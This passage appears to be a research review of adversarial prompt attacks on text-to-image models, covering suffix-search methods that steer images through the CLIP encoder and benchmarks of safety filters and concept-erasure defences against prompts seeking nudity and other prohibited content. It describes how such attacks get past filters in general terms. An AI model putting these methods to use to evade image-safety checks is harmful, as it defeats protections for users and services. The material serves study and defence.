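| Greedy search | 0.255 | 0.204 |
| Gradient search | 0.226 | 0.189 |
| Genetic search | 0.203 | 0.186 |

Random characters had almost no effect, so the effect depends on which characters the program finds. The scores had a standard deviation of about 0.04, so the small difference between genetic and gradient search in the last column is unimportant. The study reports average similarity, which can't be converted into the share of attempts in which the object disappeared.

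Adding a suffix beginning with "E" to the prompt "A black bicycle against a brick wall" produced pictures related to a robot. Zhuang and colleagues wondered whether "wall" and "E" had combined into the name of the film *WALL-E*. They tested this by adding "E" alone, adding "WALLE", and changing "wall" to "wall-E". The last change sometimes produced a robot, but all three left the CLIP score close to its original 0.293. The full suffix reduced it to 0.217, so the other characters in the suffix must have contributed.

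Five keyboard characters, chosen from 95 printable ones, can form about 7.7 billion strings, far fewer than five tokens can. Characters may also carry less information than tokens. When Shahgir and colleagues restricted their own search to single ASCII characters, the suffixes could remove "on a flower" from a picture of a bee but could not move the bee to a leaf. The researchers suspect that such characters can disturb an embedding without adding a new subject to it.

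### The tree search of November 2025

In *CAHS-Attack*, Xia, Dai and colleagues (2025) returned to the first of Zhuang and colleagues' tasks, again with Stable Diffusion 1.4 and its CLIP encoder. Their program first uses a genetic algorithm to change three characters inside the prompt, as in "bic)cle", and then uses a tree search to add a three-character suffix.

The program uses Monte Carlo tree search, where each branch of the tree adds one character to the suffix. It follows the branches that have produced the lowest similarity to the original prompt so far, tries a new character, and fills any remaining places at random. It then measures the similarity of the completed prompt and updates the averages along the path. The method normally relies on those averages alone, but Xia and colleagues also save the best completed suffix because averaging could hide a rare good one.

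The tests used short prompts of the form "A photo of" followed by one of 1,000 object names, and longer prompts written by ChatGPT. Each evaluation used 50,000 images. The method lowered the average CLIP score from 0.279 to 0.149 on short prompts and from 0.318 to 0.253 on long prompts. The five-character genetic search lowered the short-prompt score only to 0.257.

The team's tests of the separate stages give an explanation for these figures other than tree search being much stronger than the methods of 2023. The table lists the similarity between the original and altered prompts, where 1 means no change.

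| Method | Short prompts | Long prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Five-character genetic search | 0.600 | 0.797 |
| Tree search alone | 0.622 | 0.799 |
| Edits inside the prompt alone | 0.234 | 0.388 |
| Edits inside the prompt, then "###" | 0.212 | 0.367 |
| Edits inside the prompt, then tree search | 0.185 | 0.328 |

The tree search alone was about as effective as the older method. On long prompts, its suffixes had almost no effect on the images, with a CLIP score of 0.323 compared with 0.318 for the unaltered prompts. Most of the change came from edits inside the prompt. When the prompt is just "A photo of" and the name of an object, altering three characters can easily damage the only word that identifies the object. The experiment is therefore better evidence that misspellings confuse CLIP than that short suffixes have become more powerful.

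Xia and colleagues conclude that Stable Diffusion's weakness comes from its CLIP encoder. The low similarities support this for the model they attacked, but they tested no generator with a different encoder. They also call the method black-box because it uses no gradients from the generator, but it needs the encoder's embeddings, which someone using an image service through a website normally can't see.

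### Access, cost and readability

A search that learns only from finished images needs no access to the encoder. Williams and colleagues tested one called PRISM on the harmless task of recovering the prompt behind a picture. A vision-language model writes a prompt, an image generator draws it, and the vision-language model compares the result with the original picture and revises the prompt. The team ran six of these searches in parallel for five rounds, producing about 30 prompts. This is far fewer than the 10,000 queries of the earlier attack, but each prompt requires generating an image and calling a large model.

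Researchers can also train a language model to write suffixes. Most of the computation then happens during training, and each new suffix takes only as long as generating a few words. The model may need access to an encoder or a generator during training, but not when it writes suffixes. Image captioners work in a similar way on harmless material. BLIP-2, the captioner in the same comparison, was faster than every search method and wrote ordinary English. Its developers did not train it to write adversarial suffixes, so its results are weak evidence of how well a model trained to do so would steer the generated image.

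| Family | Access during the search | Main cost | Typical result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient search | Encoder's weights and gradients | Many encoder runs and a backward pass at each step | Fragments and unrelated words |
| Genetic search | Encoder's embeddings | About 1,000 candidates per prompt in the five-character study | Arbitrary characters |
| Tree search | Encoder's embeddings | Repeated encoder runs along many branches | Arbitrary characters |
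| Trial and error on outputs | Finished images | An image for every trial | Readable if a language model writes the prompts |
| Trained language model | None once training ends | Training, then little per suffix | Can be readable |

Gradient access may help less than the table suggests. Williams and colleagues tested how well several methods could recover 100 prompts that people had written for Stable Diffusion from the images those prompts produced. GCG performed about as well as a random search that tried arbitrary single-token swaps and kept the best. Both came close to their best result within 25 steps. PEZ, which also uses gradients, improved more slowly but eventually did better on most measures. The team could not explain why gradients helped GCG so little.

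The same experiment shows the weakness of judging prompts by CLIP similarity alone. Every search method that optimised CLIP similarity found prompts that scored higher than the originals but often produced less similar pictures. The prompts from PRISM and BLIP-2 had lower CLIP scores, but PRISM's gave the closest images, followed by those from BLIP-2 and PEZ. A search program can raise the CLIP score by exploiting quirks of the encoder that have little effect on the generated image.

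Unreadable results are common because the basic score doesn't reward grammar. For a portrait of a goblin covered in branches, GCG's prompt included "greener", "frightening" and "criticalrole", the name of a web series based on Dungeons & Dragons. Each word suggests part of the picture, but together they don't form a sentence. The score can also include a reward for text to which a language model assigns a high probability. With this reward, another gradient method produced "character from Magic Treefolk depicting Green Elf head with smile", which reads like a caption, although Magic Treefolk doesn't seem to exist.

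The evidence is mixed on whether rewarding readability makes prompts less effective. Williams and colleagues found that the reward brought this method's images closer to the originals, perhaps because the prompts it had to recover were in human language. Melamed and colleagues found that a similar reward did not improve the match to the original prompt, and Cardoso and colleagues found that a strong one made their search less effective.

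## 2023 to 2024: why nonsense steers the picture, and when it fails

A search program can always return the best-scoring suffix it has found, but that suffix often leaves the picture unchanged. In the entity-swap tests, Shahgir and colleagues generated five images per suffix with Stable Diffusion 2.1 and counted a success only if at least three matched the goal sentence and not the original. A picture with both a cabin and a backpack did not count. A vision-language model judged whether the swap had succeeded in each image. On a sample of 200 images, it agreed with the majority of three people 86 percent of the time.

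The suffixes succeeded in 26.4 percent of attempts on the 100 hand-made pairs and in 18.9 percent on the 1,000 pairs from COCO captions. The COCO pairs are a harder test because, even without a suffix, the generator drew their goal sentences correctly only 70 percent of the time, compared with 82 percent for the hand-made pairs. Some COCO pairs, such as "Herd of zebras" and "Images of zebras", also differ too little to produce different pictures.

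### The same swap in both directions

Success depended heavily on which object the prompt named and which one the suffix had to produce.

| Scene | Swap | Success | Reverse swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swimming in a lake | horse to swan | 90% | 0% |
| Swimming in an aquarium | fish to turtle | 90% | 0% |
| In the sky at sunset | plane to hot air balloon | 80% | 0% |
| Dancing in the rain | human to robot | 60% | 0% |
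| On a mountain | cabin to backpack | 90% | 20% |
| Reading in a library | man to woman | 70% | 50% |
| Beside a treasure chest | dragon to knight | 0% | 0% |

Each figure comes from only ten suffixes. If the true success rate were 20 percent, there would still be about a one in nine chance of all ten failing. But luck doesn't plausibly explain nine successes in one direction and none in the other. The search had the same budget in both directions, so the cause is probably in the generator or its text encoder.

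### What predicts success

Shahgir and colleagues first suspected that unusual prompts would be easier to attack. For example, a horse swimming in a lake is a less natural scene than a swan swimming in one. They used a language model to compare the perplexity of the two sentences in each pair, but the difference in perplexity had almost no correlation with the attack's success (r = 0.05, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 or −1 a perfect one).

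Two other measures did better. The base success rate is the share of images that match the goal sentence when the generator receives only that sentence. The team estimated it from 64 images per sentence. Stable Diffusion often fails at simple scenes, such as a dragon guarding a treasure, and a suffix is unlikely to produce a picture the model can't draw from a plain request. The correlation between the base success rate and the suffixes' success was 0.28.

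The other measure concerns what the model draws by default when nobody names the object. The team replaced the noun with a padding token, which gives a sentence like "A ___ swimming in a lake". If b is this blank sentence, g the goal and o the original, the measure is

Δ = d(g, b) − d(o, b)

where d is the distance between the embeddings of two sentences. A negative Δ means that the goal lies nearer to the default than the original does. (The formula printed in the paper subtracts similarities, which would reverse the sign, but the paper's wording and examples fit a difference in distance.)

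For "A ___ in an aquarium", Stable Diffusion strongly favours a turtle, though a person might expect a fish. Changing a turtle into a fish therefore goes against the model's default, with a Δ of +0.05, and every attempt failed. In the other direction, Δ is negative, and nine attempts in ten succeeded. Across all the hand-made pairs, the correlation between Δ and success was −0.39.

The table combines the two measures. Shahgir and colleagues called the base success rate high if at least 90 percent of the unaided images matched.

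| Base success rate of the goal | Goal nearer to the default | Success, hand-made pairs | Success, COCO pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Yes | 60.0% | 34.9% |
| High | No | 17.1% | 21.3% |
| Low | Yes | 17.4% | 12.9% |
| Low | No | 4.7% | 8.7% |

The COCO figures deserve more weight because each COCO group has more than 220 pairs, compared with 19 to 31 in each hand-made group, and because a program chose the pairs. Suffixes in the best COCO group succeed four times as often as those in the worst, compared with about thirteen times for the hand-made pairs. Even in the best COCO group, two thirds of the suffixes fail. The ability to draw the goal seems to matter more than the default in the COCO data, whereas the two matter about equally in the hand-made set.

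Stable Diffusion 1.4 showed a similar pattern on the hand-made pairs, with 55.3 percent success in the best group and 6.2 percent in the worst. The predictors therefore do predict success, but weakly, since a correlation of −0.39 accounts for about 15 percent of the variation. Shahgir and colleagues did not change a model's default and repeat the search, so they can't rule out that some other property of the encoder causes both the default and the asymmetry.

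### Verbs, numbers and adverbs

Shahariar, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Attacks on Parts of Speech*, extended the test beyond nouns. They used COCO captions to make 100 pairs for each of six parts of speech. The captions in each pair differed by one word, such as a Halloween costume and a Chinese costume. They used the search method of Shahgir and colleagues on Stable Diffusion 1.5, but with ten suffix tokens instead of five. The suffix could contain the target word in the unrestricted setting, but the restricted setting excluded that word and its pieces.

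| Part of speech | Success, unrestricted | Success, restricted | Critical tokens out of ten, unrestricted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noun | 65% | 51% | 7.8 |
| Proper noun | 40% | 31% | 8.2 |
| Adjective | 29% | 24% | 7.9 |
| Verb | 15% | 12% | 8.2 |
| Numeral | 13% | 11% | 8.6 |
| Adverb | 3% | 1% | 9.0 |

The 65 percent for nouns does not mean that this attack was more than twice as strong as the earlier one. Shahariar and colleagues ran the search five times for each pair and counted a success if any of the five suffixes worked. A search that works 20 percent of the time would have a 67 percent chance of succeeding at least once in five independent runs. They also used a different automatic test, which compares each image's CLIP similarity to the two sentences. Two people who checked 15 pairs for each part of speech broadly agreed with its ranking.

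To explain the differences, the team counted critical tokens, the ones whose removal makes a suffix fail. They replaced every combination of the suffix's tokens with end-of-text markers and used a vision-language model to check whether each new image still matched the goal. On average, 7.8 of the ten tokens in a successful noun suffix were critical. When the team removed some or all of these, only 19.5 percent of the noun attacks still worked. They concluded that verbs, numerals and adverbs are harder to attack because the search has to find more tokens that work together.

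The team's description of the critical-token count is ambiguous. Taken literally, it is the smallest number of tokens whose removal breaks a suffix, so a high count would mean the suffix is hard to break. The team instead takes it to mean that most of the tokens have to be present, which better fits the steep fall in success after partial removal. Even so, the count explains little about why some types of suffix succeed more often than others. Adjective suffixes had slightly fewer critical tokens than proper-noun suffixes but succeeded less often, and the average for adverbs comes from three suffixes.

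The base success rate offers a simpler explanation. Stable Diffusion often draws the wrong number of birds or sheep when a prompt specifies one, so a suffix that asks for a different number is unlikely to work. The two human judges found that most sets of images from the numeral attacks matched neither the original number nor the goal. Many adverbs barely affect a picture. For example, the generator draws much the same bench for "beautifully shaded by a tree" as for "partly shaded by a tree".

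Colours were also hard to change. Shahgir and colleagues never managed to turn a red car blue. Shahariar and colleagues turned some white swans black, but they used twice as many tokens and made five tries for each pair.

Many of the altered images were blends. An attempt to change a car into a motorcycle often produced both vehicles, and the black swan could come out partly white. Shahariar and colleagues found such blends mostly with nouns, proper nouns and adjectives. They suggest that the number of critical tokens also explains this, but the scenes themselves may be enough to explain it, because two vehicles fit in one picture while a person can't stand and lie down at the same time.

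### How the suffix reaches the image

The structure of CLIP's text encoder helps explain the blends. Its attention lets each token take in information only from the tokens before it, according to *TEA*, a paper on concept erasure (Farashah, Shi and colleagues, 2026). A suffix therefore can't change the embedding of "horse". That embedding reaches the image model intact, and the suffix has to outweigh it.

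A suffix added to "A horse swimming in a lake." can affect 69 of the 77 positions in the padded prompt. The start marker and the sentence, including its full stop, take up the first eight. The rest hold the suffix's own tokens, the end-of-text marker and the padding. *SafeGuider* (2025), a paper on a safety system, identifies the end-of-text marker as the main place where Stable Diffusion 1.4's encoder gathers information from the whole prompt. This was true for every prompt in a set of ordinary captions and a set of adversarial prompts.

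Shahariar and colleagues tested whether the suffix needs to interact with the prompt inside the encoder. They encoded the two separately, so neither could influence the other's embeddings, and joined the results before generating the image. In all their successful examples, the image still matched the goal. The suffix therefore works much like a second prompt, and the search does not depend on an interaction between the suffix and the words before it.

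### Meaning in the fragments

The second prompt seems to get its meaning from words in the suffix that are related to the target. To change a backpack into a cabin, Shahgir and colleagues' program produced "titanic tycoon cottages caleb dojo", which is nonsense as a sentence but contains "cottages", a word close to the target. The suffix for a turtle contained "tortoise", and the one that moved an owl from a forest to a shopping mall contained "mall". A suffix of only two tokens, "chained porsche", turned a red panda into a car.

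Banning the target word did not stop this. When Shahgir and colleagues excluded the token for "castle", the program used "palace", "chateau" and "fort", or split the word into "ca st le". The restricted search in the later study also excluded pieces of the target word but still found related words, such as "ravens" and "crow" for a black swan, and "golden" and "chardonnay" for yellow grapes. The ban reduced the success rate for nouns from 65 to 51 percent.

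Shahariar and colleagues tried to change an object's colour with suffixes of 5, 20 or 50 single characters rather than words, and the pictures stayed the same. They describe only a few examples, but the result agrees with Shahgir and colleagues' failure to add a new subject with single characters.

Each fragment's contribution is harder to measure. Shahariar and colleagues used heatmaps of the cross-attention layers to link words in a suffix to parts of the image. *When and Where do Data Poisons Attack Textual Inversion?* (2025) notes that the encoder mixes information between tokens before the embeddings reach those layers, so a map can't isolate the effect of a single token. The removal tests are better evidence, and they indicate that apparently meaningless tokens often matter too, since most suffixes needed more than the one or two tokens a reader would recognise.

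### CLIP's weak sense of word order

Shahgir and colleagues also point to the weak effect of word order, which had led them to replace several tokens at once. If order hardly matters, "tortoise" at the end of a prompt may affect the image as much as "fish" at the beginning.

There is good evidence for this weakness when CLIP matches texts with images. The Winoground test uses pairs of captions with the same words in different orders. Models like CLIP score only slightly above chance on it, according to the review of earlier work in *On the Brittleness of CLIP Text Encoders* (2025). *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh, 2025) found the same problem with attributes. Given a picture of an orange square and a blue triangle, CLIP had to choose between the correct caption and one with the colours swapped. It was right 50 to 56 percent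 of the time on three sets of artificial images.

They then examined the text embeddings alone, training a simple linear classifier for each object to read its attribute from a caption's embedding. The classifiers were right at least 99 percent of the time, even for combinations that were not in their training data. Accuracy was only 85 percent with embeddings from a control encoder, which they had trained to recognise attributes without connecting them to objects. CLIP's text embeddings therefore record which colour belongs to which object, but this information is lost when CLIP compares a text with an image.

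This weakens the argument from word order. An image generator learns during training how to use the text embeddings instead of making that comparison, so CLIP's poor matching scores are weak evidence of what the generator can extract. The attack experiments also provide only slight support, because the search that replaces several tokens at once was hardly better than the single-swap search. The argument doesn't explain the asymmetry either, because if order were irrelevant, "horse" followed by words for a swan would be much the same input as "swan" followed by words for a horse.

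### Default images

The remaining explanation is that the model falls back on familiar pictures when it doesn't recognise the words. Simonen, Kiviniemi and colleagues (2025) tested this on Midjourney in *An Exploration of Default Images in Text-to-Image Generation*. They wrote 130 prompts that the model was unlikely to know, including invented names, altered words, web addresses, and words in Finnish and Tagalog. With a fixed random seed, unrelated prompts repeatedly produced the same few pictures, such as a portrait of a woman with a bird on her head. They identified ten of these default images.

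They also looked for the effect in 757,728 images that Midjourney users had made with short prompts. About 5 percent belonged to groups of similar images with dissimilar prompts. This figure is rough because it depends on the similarity thresholds, and it applies only to prompts of up to 25 characters.

Default images explain some of the gibberish of 2022 well, because several unrelated strings can lead to the same picture, but they are a poor explanation for adversarial suffixes. When Simonen and colleagues put an unknown term into a longer prompt, Midjourney usually drew the words it recognised and the default image disappeared. In an entity swap, the prompt contains a familiar noun and the suffix usually contains familiar words related to the target, so the model can draw from those instead of producing a default image.

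The default that Shahgir and colleagues measured instead comes from the rest of the sentence. Simonen and colleagues found something similar when they asked for a woman with a black raven on her head but replaced "raven" with an invented word. The image looked almost as if a raven were there, so the surrounding words had apparently supplied much of the missing object. A suffix may not need to push as strongly towards an object that the surrounding words already suggest, which would explain why a turtle is easier to produce in an aquarium than a fish.

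The evidence therefore best supports a combination of two explanations. Recognisable fragments in the suffix account for the subject it adds, while the model's abilities and its defaults for the scene help determine whether that subject prevails in the image. Word order may also contribute, but the experiments have not isolated its effect.

### From one prompt to another

If a suffix acts as a second prompt, it should also work after other prompts, and Shahariar and colleagues found that it often does. One suffix produced a motorcycle whether the original sentence had a big plane, a big car or a big bird getting ready to take off. That suffix contained "motorcycle" and "bike", so the result is unsurprising. But a restricted suffix for "blue" also worked on purple, green and yellow cups, and one for "watching", which contained "gazing", worked on cats that were napping, jumping or running.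 A suffix for "Halloween" worked on prompts for a Santa hat, a floppy hat and a cowboy hat.

These examples change one word and keep the rest of the scene. Shahariar and colleagues give no success rate for transfer, so it is unclear how well a suffix works after an entirely different sentence. Reusing a suffix still saves time and effort. One search took about eight minutes on a single graphics card, and a person who copies the result needs neither the search program nor access to the encoder.

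### From one encoder to another

Suffixes that Shahariar and colleagues found with Stable Diffusion 1.5 also worked on version 1.4, which has the same CLIP encoder. They failed on version 2.1, which uses OpenCLIP, a similar encoder trained separately. Shahgir and colleagues found no transfer between versions 1.4 and 2.1 in either direction, and suffixes from both failed on DALL-E 3. Shahgir's group suspects that the training data makes the difference, but did not compare encoders that differed only in their data. Failures on commercial services are hard to interpret because, as Simonen and colleagues mention, some services rewrite prompts before generating an image.

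The lack of transfer is hard to explain if fragments carry the meaning, because "tortoise" should suggest a turtle to any encoder that has learned English. Perhaps the familiar words bring in the target while the other tokens weaken the original noun's influence in a way that works on only one encoder. The high number of critical tokens is consistent with this, but neither team tested it. Both teams also report the failures without rates, so the attacks could occasionally succeed on another model.

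There is little evidence about the encoders in newer generators. No entity-swap test on T5 seems to have been published. For general-purpose language models, the *InGuard* tests are only indirect evidence, because they used existing adversarial prompts for sexual content rather than new suffixes. Farashah and colleagues ran three collections of such prompts on generators without added protection. Averaged over the collections, an automatic detector counted 92.6 percent of attempts as successful on Stable Diffusion 1.4, 42.8 percent on Stable Diffusion 3.5 and 66.2 percent on FLUX.1.

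*Erased, But Not Forgotten* (2025) cites T5's embeddings, which represent whole sentences more than single words, as the reason for weaker transfer to FLUX. The figures from Farashah and colleagues don't settle whether this explanation is correct. FLUX.1 relies more heavily on T5 than Stable Diffusion 3.5 does, yet its rate was higher. The generators also differ in training data and image models, so the comparison can't isolate the encoder's effect.

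Unlike CLIP's attention, T5's runs in both directions, so tokens at the end of a prompt can alter the embedding of "horse" as well as add embeddings of their own. This gives a search program another way to weaken the original noun. It also lets the encoder use the original sentence when processing the suffix, which could make stray words less effective. An entity-swap experiment on a generator that uses only T5 could measure which effect is larger.

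## 2023 to 2026: filters and concept erasure under test

A safety filter and an image generator may interpret the same prompt differently, so a prompt may pass the filter and still produce a prohibited image. From 2023 on, researchers demonstrated this on open generators and commercial services.

### A benchmark for filters

In *T2I-RiskyPrompt*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured how well several common filters handle this problem. They read the usage policies of seven companies and services, including Midjourney and Google, and derived six categories of risk: pornography, violence, disturbing content, illegal activities, copyright infringement and political sensitivity. These contain 14 subcategories, none of which covers hate or disrespect for a culture.

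The team collected 12,251 prompts, had a language model rewrite them more clearly, and removed near-duplicates. They generated images with Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1 and kept the 6,432 prompts that produced the intended content. A vision-language model judged whether images were risky. The risk ratio is the share of prompts that give at least one risky image in two tries, so it is higher than a rate per image.

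Without a filter, Stable Diffusion 1.4 had a risk ratio of 0.79 and Stable Diffusion 3 had a ratio of 0.92. Zhang and colleagues conclude that more capable generators are riskier, perhaps because they follow instructions better. The prompts favour this result because they were selected partly using Stable Diffusion 3. But HiDream, a capable model that was not used in the selection, also had a high ratio, at 0.90.

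In tests on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with the full benchmark, a word list reduced the risk ratio to 0.12 and a text classifier reduced it to 0.17. An image classifier for sexual content left it at 0.66, and Q16, an image classifier for other inappropriate content, left it at 0.51. All four together reduced it to 0.09. Unlike some newer detectors, none of these filters specifically targets adversarial prompts.

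The word list had an unusual advantage because GPT-4o had extracted its keywords from the benchmark's own prompts. The list includes "bag", "store" and "ants", which would block many ordinary requests. The study gives no false-positive rate for any of the filters, so it doesn't show which of them a service could use in practice.

For the attack tests, the team used five existing methods to alter 50 prompts from each subcategory. One optimises the text, as a suffix search does, and three use a language model to reword the prompt. The table gives the risk ratios.

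| Filter | No attack | Optimised text | Four other methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word list | 0.02 | 0.64 | 0.10 to 0.41 |
| Text classifier | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.27 to 0.52 |
| Image classifier for sexual content | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.71 to 0.79 |
| Q16 image classifier | 0.47 | 0.58 | 0.53 to 0.57 |
| All four together | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.03 to 0.25 |

The word list failed badly against optimised text, but the text classifier was hardly affected. According to Zhang and colleagues, the classifier works on features from CLIP's text encoder, and Stable Diffusion 1.4 also uses CLIP. A strange string that carries a risky meaning for the generator therefore probably carries it for the filter too. Prompts reworded by a language model worked better against this classifier, probably because they only hint at the risky content.

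In the first column, the image classifiers already missed many of the images without an attack, and the attacks raised the ratio by no more than 0.12. This suggests that the main problem is each classifier's limited range, although Zhang and colleagues interpret the high ratios as a sign that attacks easily defeat the classifiers. On the full benchmark, the classifier for sexual content cut the ratio for explicit pornography from 0.98 to 0.17 but made almost no difference to violence.

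The word list's starting value of 0.02 is also suspiciously low compared with 0.12 on the full benchmark. For weapons and conflict, the ratio was 0.22 on the full set and zero in the sample. The chance of getting zero with 50 randomly chosen prompts is less than one in 100,000, so either the sample was not random or some other setting had changed. This discrepancy is far too small to explain the rise to 0.64, but the exact values may not apply to the whole benchmark.

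### Why an erased subject can return

Concept erasure changes the generator itself, so there is no separate filter that could misclassify the prompt. But the developer still has to specify what to erase, usually in words. Most of the defences that Zhang and colleagues tested used ten keywords for each kind of unsafe content, or 50 each for politicians and cartoon characters.

Some methods edit the cross-attention layers so that the embeddings of the listed words no longer have their usual effect. Others retrain the text encoder to give an unsafe prompt the embedding of a safe one. The second approach leaves the image model unchanged, so the model can still generate the subject if it receives a suitable embedding. Training redirects a limited number of prompts, but the encoder can produce a vast number of other embeddings. If some of these still lead to the subject, a search program may find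 tokens that produce them.

A subject with many names and appearances is especially hard to remove in this way. One editing method left the risk ratio for cartoon characters at 0.85, slightly above the original model's 0.83.

In *ForceForget*, Han and Li (2026) tested ten earlier methods for suppressing nudity in Stable Diffusion 1.4, using three collections of adversarial prompts. With nine of the ten, fewer than 82 percent of the images were safe on at least one collection. A method could do well on one collection and poorly on another, as one would expect if it blocks some ways of prompting for nudity but not others.

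They also gave some of the altered models a starting picture along with the prompt. When that picture contained nudity, five earlier methods made only 8 to 29 percent of the results safe. This is weak evidence that the models could still generate nudity themselves, because they may have preserved what was already in the picture. A harmless starting picture is a better test, and with one, between 59 and 94 percent of the results were safe. Two of the models produced nudity in about 40 percent of cases. The prompt asked for nudity directly, so even ordinary wording still worked.

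Han and Li's own method trains the generator with a reward based on the finished image. The reward falls when an image classifier detects sexual content and rises when the image matches a cleaned-up caption. They also add a small trainable layer for the last four token positions, which contain only padding in a short prompt. In each of the three collections, at least 99.6 percent of the images were safe. Judging the image during training may make the erasure less dependent on particular words, although the training prompts were just a few words such as "nudity".

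### The July 2026 comparison

Safety methods can achieve very low attack success rates, but this can have drawbacks that common quality measures miss. In *The Illusion of High Utility in Safety Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Yousaf, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) compared eight earlier safety methods with their own, SAGE. They tested the methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with four collections of adversarial prompts and one of direct prompts for sexual content, and counted successful attacks with an automatic nudity detector.

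The TIFA test measured quality with 4,081 harmless prompts and 25,829 questions about the resulting images. For a prompt about three golden retrievers, one question could be how many dogs there are. A vision-language model answers from the image, and the score is the percentage of correct answers. The table also gives CLIPScore, which measures only the overall similarity between image and prompt.

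| Method | Average attack success | TIFA | CLIPScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 67.6% | 76.3 | 26.5 |
| SLD | 59.8% | 73.9 | 25.5 |
| RECE | 18.1% | 74.8 | 26.0 |
| MACE | 7.4% | 62.6 | 23.8 |
| STEREO | 2.5% | 69.9 | 24.6 |
| SAGE | 1.2% | 75.4 | 26.4 |
| DES | 1.0% | 71.6 | 25.5 |
| AdvUnlearn | 0.4% | 63.1 | 23.9 |

Two methods had lower attack rates than SAGE but lost more quality. DES, which retrains the text encoder, lost 4.7 points on TIFA overall and 13 points on questions about food. The usual measures showed little of this damage. Its CLIPScore fell by one point, and its Fréchet inception distance improved from 17.23 to 16.23. AdvUnlearn's score on counting questions fell from 63.6 to 44.5, and a user would notice the wrong number of objects even in a realistic picture.

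Yousaf and colleagues trace this loss to the text embeddings. They measure the spread of a batch of B harmless prompts as

S = (1/B) Σ ‖zᵢ − z̄‖²

where zᵢ is the embedding of prompt i and z̄ is the average embedding. DES reduced the spread to 80 percent of its original value and AdvUnlearn reduced it to about 72 percent. When embeddings move closer together, prompts that differ in a detail, such as two dogs and three dogs, may become harder for the image model to distinguish. The researchers also checked whether each prompt kept the same nearest neighbours. Among the categories of question, those whose prompts lost the most neighbours under DES also lost the most quality (r = −0.90).

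A correlation over 11 categories can't establish the cause, but the team also intervened. SAGE is DES with two extra terms in its training loss. The first is a penalty whenever the spread falls below the original value S₀:

L = max(0, S₀ − S)

The second rewards the encoder for preserving the similarities between neighbouring prompts. Together, the two raised the TIFA score from 71.6 to 75.4, with almost no change in the attack rate. This is better evidence that the distorted embeddings caused much of the damage.

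The second term, which preserves the original neighbourhoods, also made attacks easier. In a smaller test, using it without further precautions raised average attack success from 1.1 to 4.3 percent, and to 14 percent on one collection. The embeddings of harmless prompts can point partly towards nudity, so preserving their original neighbourhoods can also make it possible to generate nudity again. Yousaf and colleagues dealt with this by adding the embedding of "nudity" to the harmless prompts' embeddings during training and preserving the neighbourhoods under that shift.

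The 1.2 percent is probably optimistic, because the team chose the number of neighbours using samples of the same test prompts. The other values they tried gave average rates of 1.4 to 4.1 percent. On Stable Diffusion 2.1, SAGE averaged 12.2 percent, and 30.8 percent on the most effective collection. Another safety method averaged 36.5 percent on that model, so SAGE still helped, but its results on one generator are a poor guide to its results on another.

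### Rewriting the prompt and checking the image

A service can also leave the generator unchanged and put checks on both sides of it. Lee, Yoon and Kang (2026), in *SPOT*, combined an automatic rewriter with an image check. A language model proposes new versions of a risky prompt, and the system chooses the version c′ with the lowest value of

J = d(c, c′) + 20 · max(0, u(c′) − 0.05)

Here d is the angle, in radians, between the embeddings of the original prompt c and the rewrite, and u is the language model's estimate, from 0 to 1, of how unsafe the rewrite is. In an invented example, a rewrite with an angle of 0.1 and a risk of 0.15 scores 2.1, while one with an angle of 0.5 and a risk of 0.04 scores 0.5. The system chooses the second, although it is further from what the user wrote. If the original prompt is already below the threshold, it scores zero and stays unchanged.

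The generator then makes an image from the chosen prompt. A safety-trained vision-language model checks the image, using the same threshold of 0.05. If the image fails, the system starts again with new rewrites, up to a fixed number of attempts.

Lee and colleagues justify leaving safe prompts alone with a simple inequality:

new risk ≥ original risk − TV

TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the old and new systems assign to any set of pictures. If half of a prompt's pictures are unsafe, reducing that share to 5 percent requires moving at least 45 percent of the total probability from unsafe pictures to safe ones. A prompt whose risk is already below 5 percent needs no change, so a method that alters its pictures reduces quality unnecessarily.

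On Stable Diffusion 1.5, the system reduced the share of inappropriate images for the main set of unsafe prompts from 51 to 4 percent. Four existing attacks raised it only to 5 or 6 percent. The system also left 97.7 percent of 3,000 harmless prompts unchanged, compared with 25.9 to 92.4 percent for three other rewriting methods.

Two features could plausibly explain why the system withstood the attacks. Rewriting can remove the tokens that an attack depends on, and the image check examines the picture regardless of the prompt. Lee and colleagues did not test the two parts separately under attack, so it is unknown how much each contributes. The check's strict threshold probably matters too. When the generator made pictures from 1,000 unsafe prompts without any rewriting, only 4.4 percent passed the check. The detectors that the team used to score its results flag only about half of such pictures,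 so the check was much stricter than the final evaluation.

For 3.6 percent of prompts, the system ran out of attempts and returned its last image even though that image had failed the check. A service could refuse these requests instead, which might remove some of the remaining unsafe images but would also block some harmless requests.

### Problems in measuring success

Most of this evidence comes from old generators. Zhang and colleagues tested their filters and attacks only on Stable Diffusion 1.4, from 2022, and the newest model in the SPOT tests was SDXL, from 2023. These models all use CLIP or its relative OpenCLIP as the text encoder. Some defences also depend on the design of the image model. Han and Li say that their extra layer works on SDXL but would need further changes to work with FLUX's joint text-image attention.

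The automatic judges add another source of error. Zhang and colleagues compared several on images from their own benchmark. Q16 recognised 48 percent of the risky images. A detector for sexual content recognised 98 percent of the explicit pornography but only 17 percent of risky images overall. A small vision-language model recognised 71 percent when given only the category definitions, and 92 percent when also given a description of what to look for in each picture. These figures don't show how often a judge flags harmless images.

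Two classifiers can also give different results for the same images. In one test by Yousaf and colleagues, the attack success rate against AdvUnlearn was 6.8 percent when measured with Stable Diffusion's built-in checker and 2.6 percent with Q16. At such low rates, much of the difference between two defences may come from the choice of classifier.

Definitions of success also vary. The risk ratio counts a prompt if either of two images is risky, whereas Lee and colleagues count every image separately. Yousaf and colleagues include text filters from Microsoft and OpenAI in one of their tables, with average attack rates of 40 and 30 percent. Those rates cover all prompts that the filter missed, whether or not they would have produced an unsafe image, so they aren't comparable with the rates for altered generators in the same table.

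The choice of test prompts can reverse a ranking. Yousaf and colleagues ran 107 prompts from one attack on two versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4, one with concepts erased by MACE and the other by RECE. The MACE version produced unsafe images 9.4 percent of the time and the RECE version 15.9 percent. Han and Li used 285 prompts from the same attack and got 26.9 percent for MACE and 4.6 percent for RECE.

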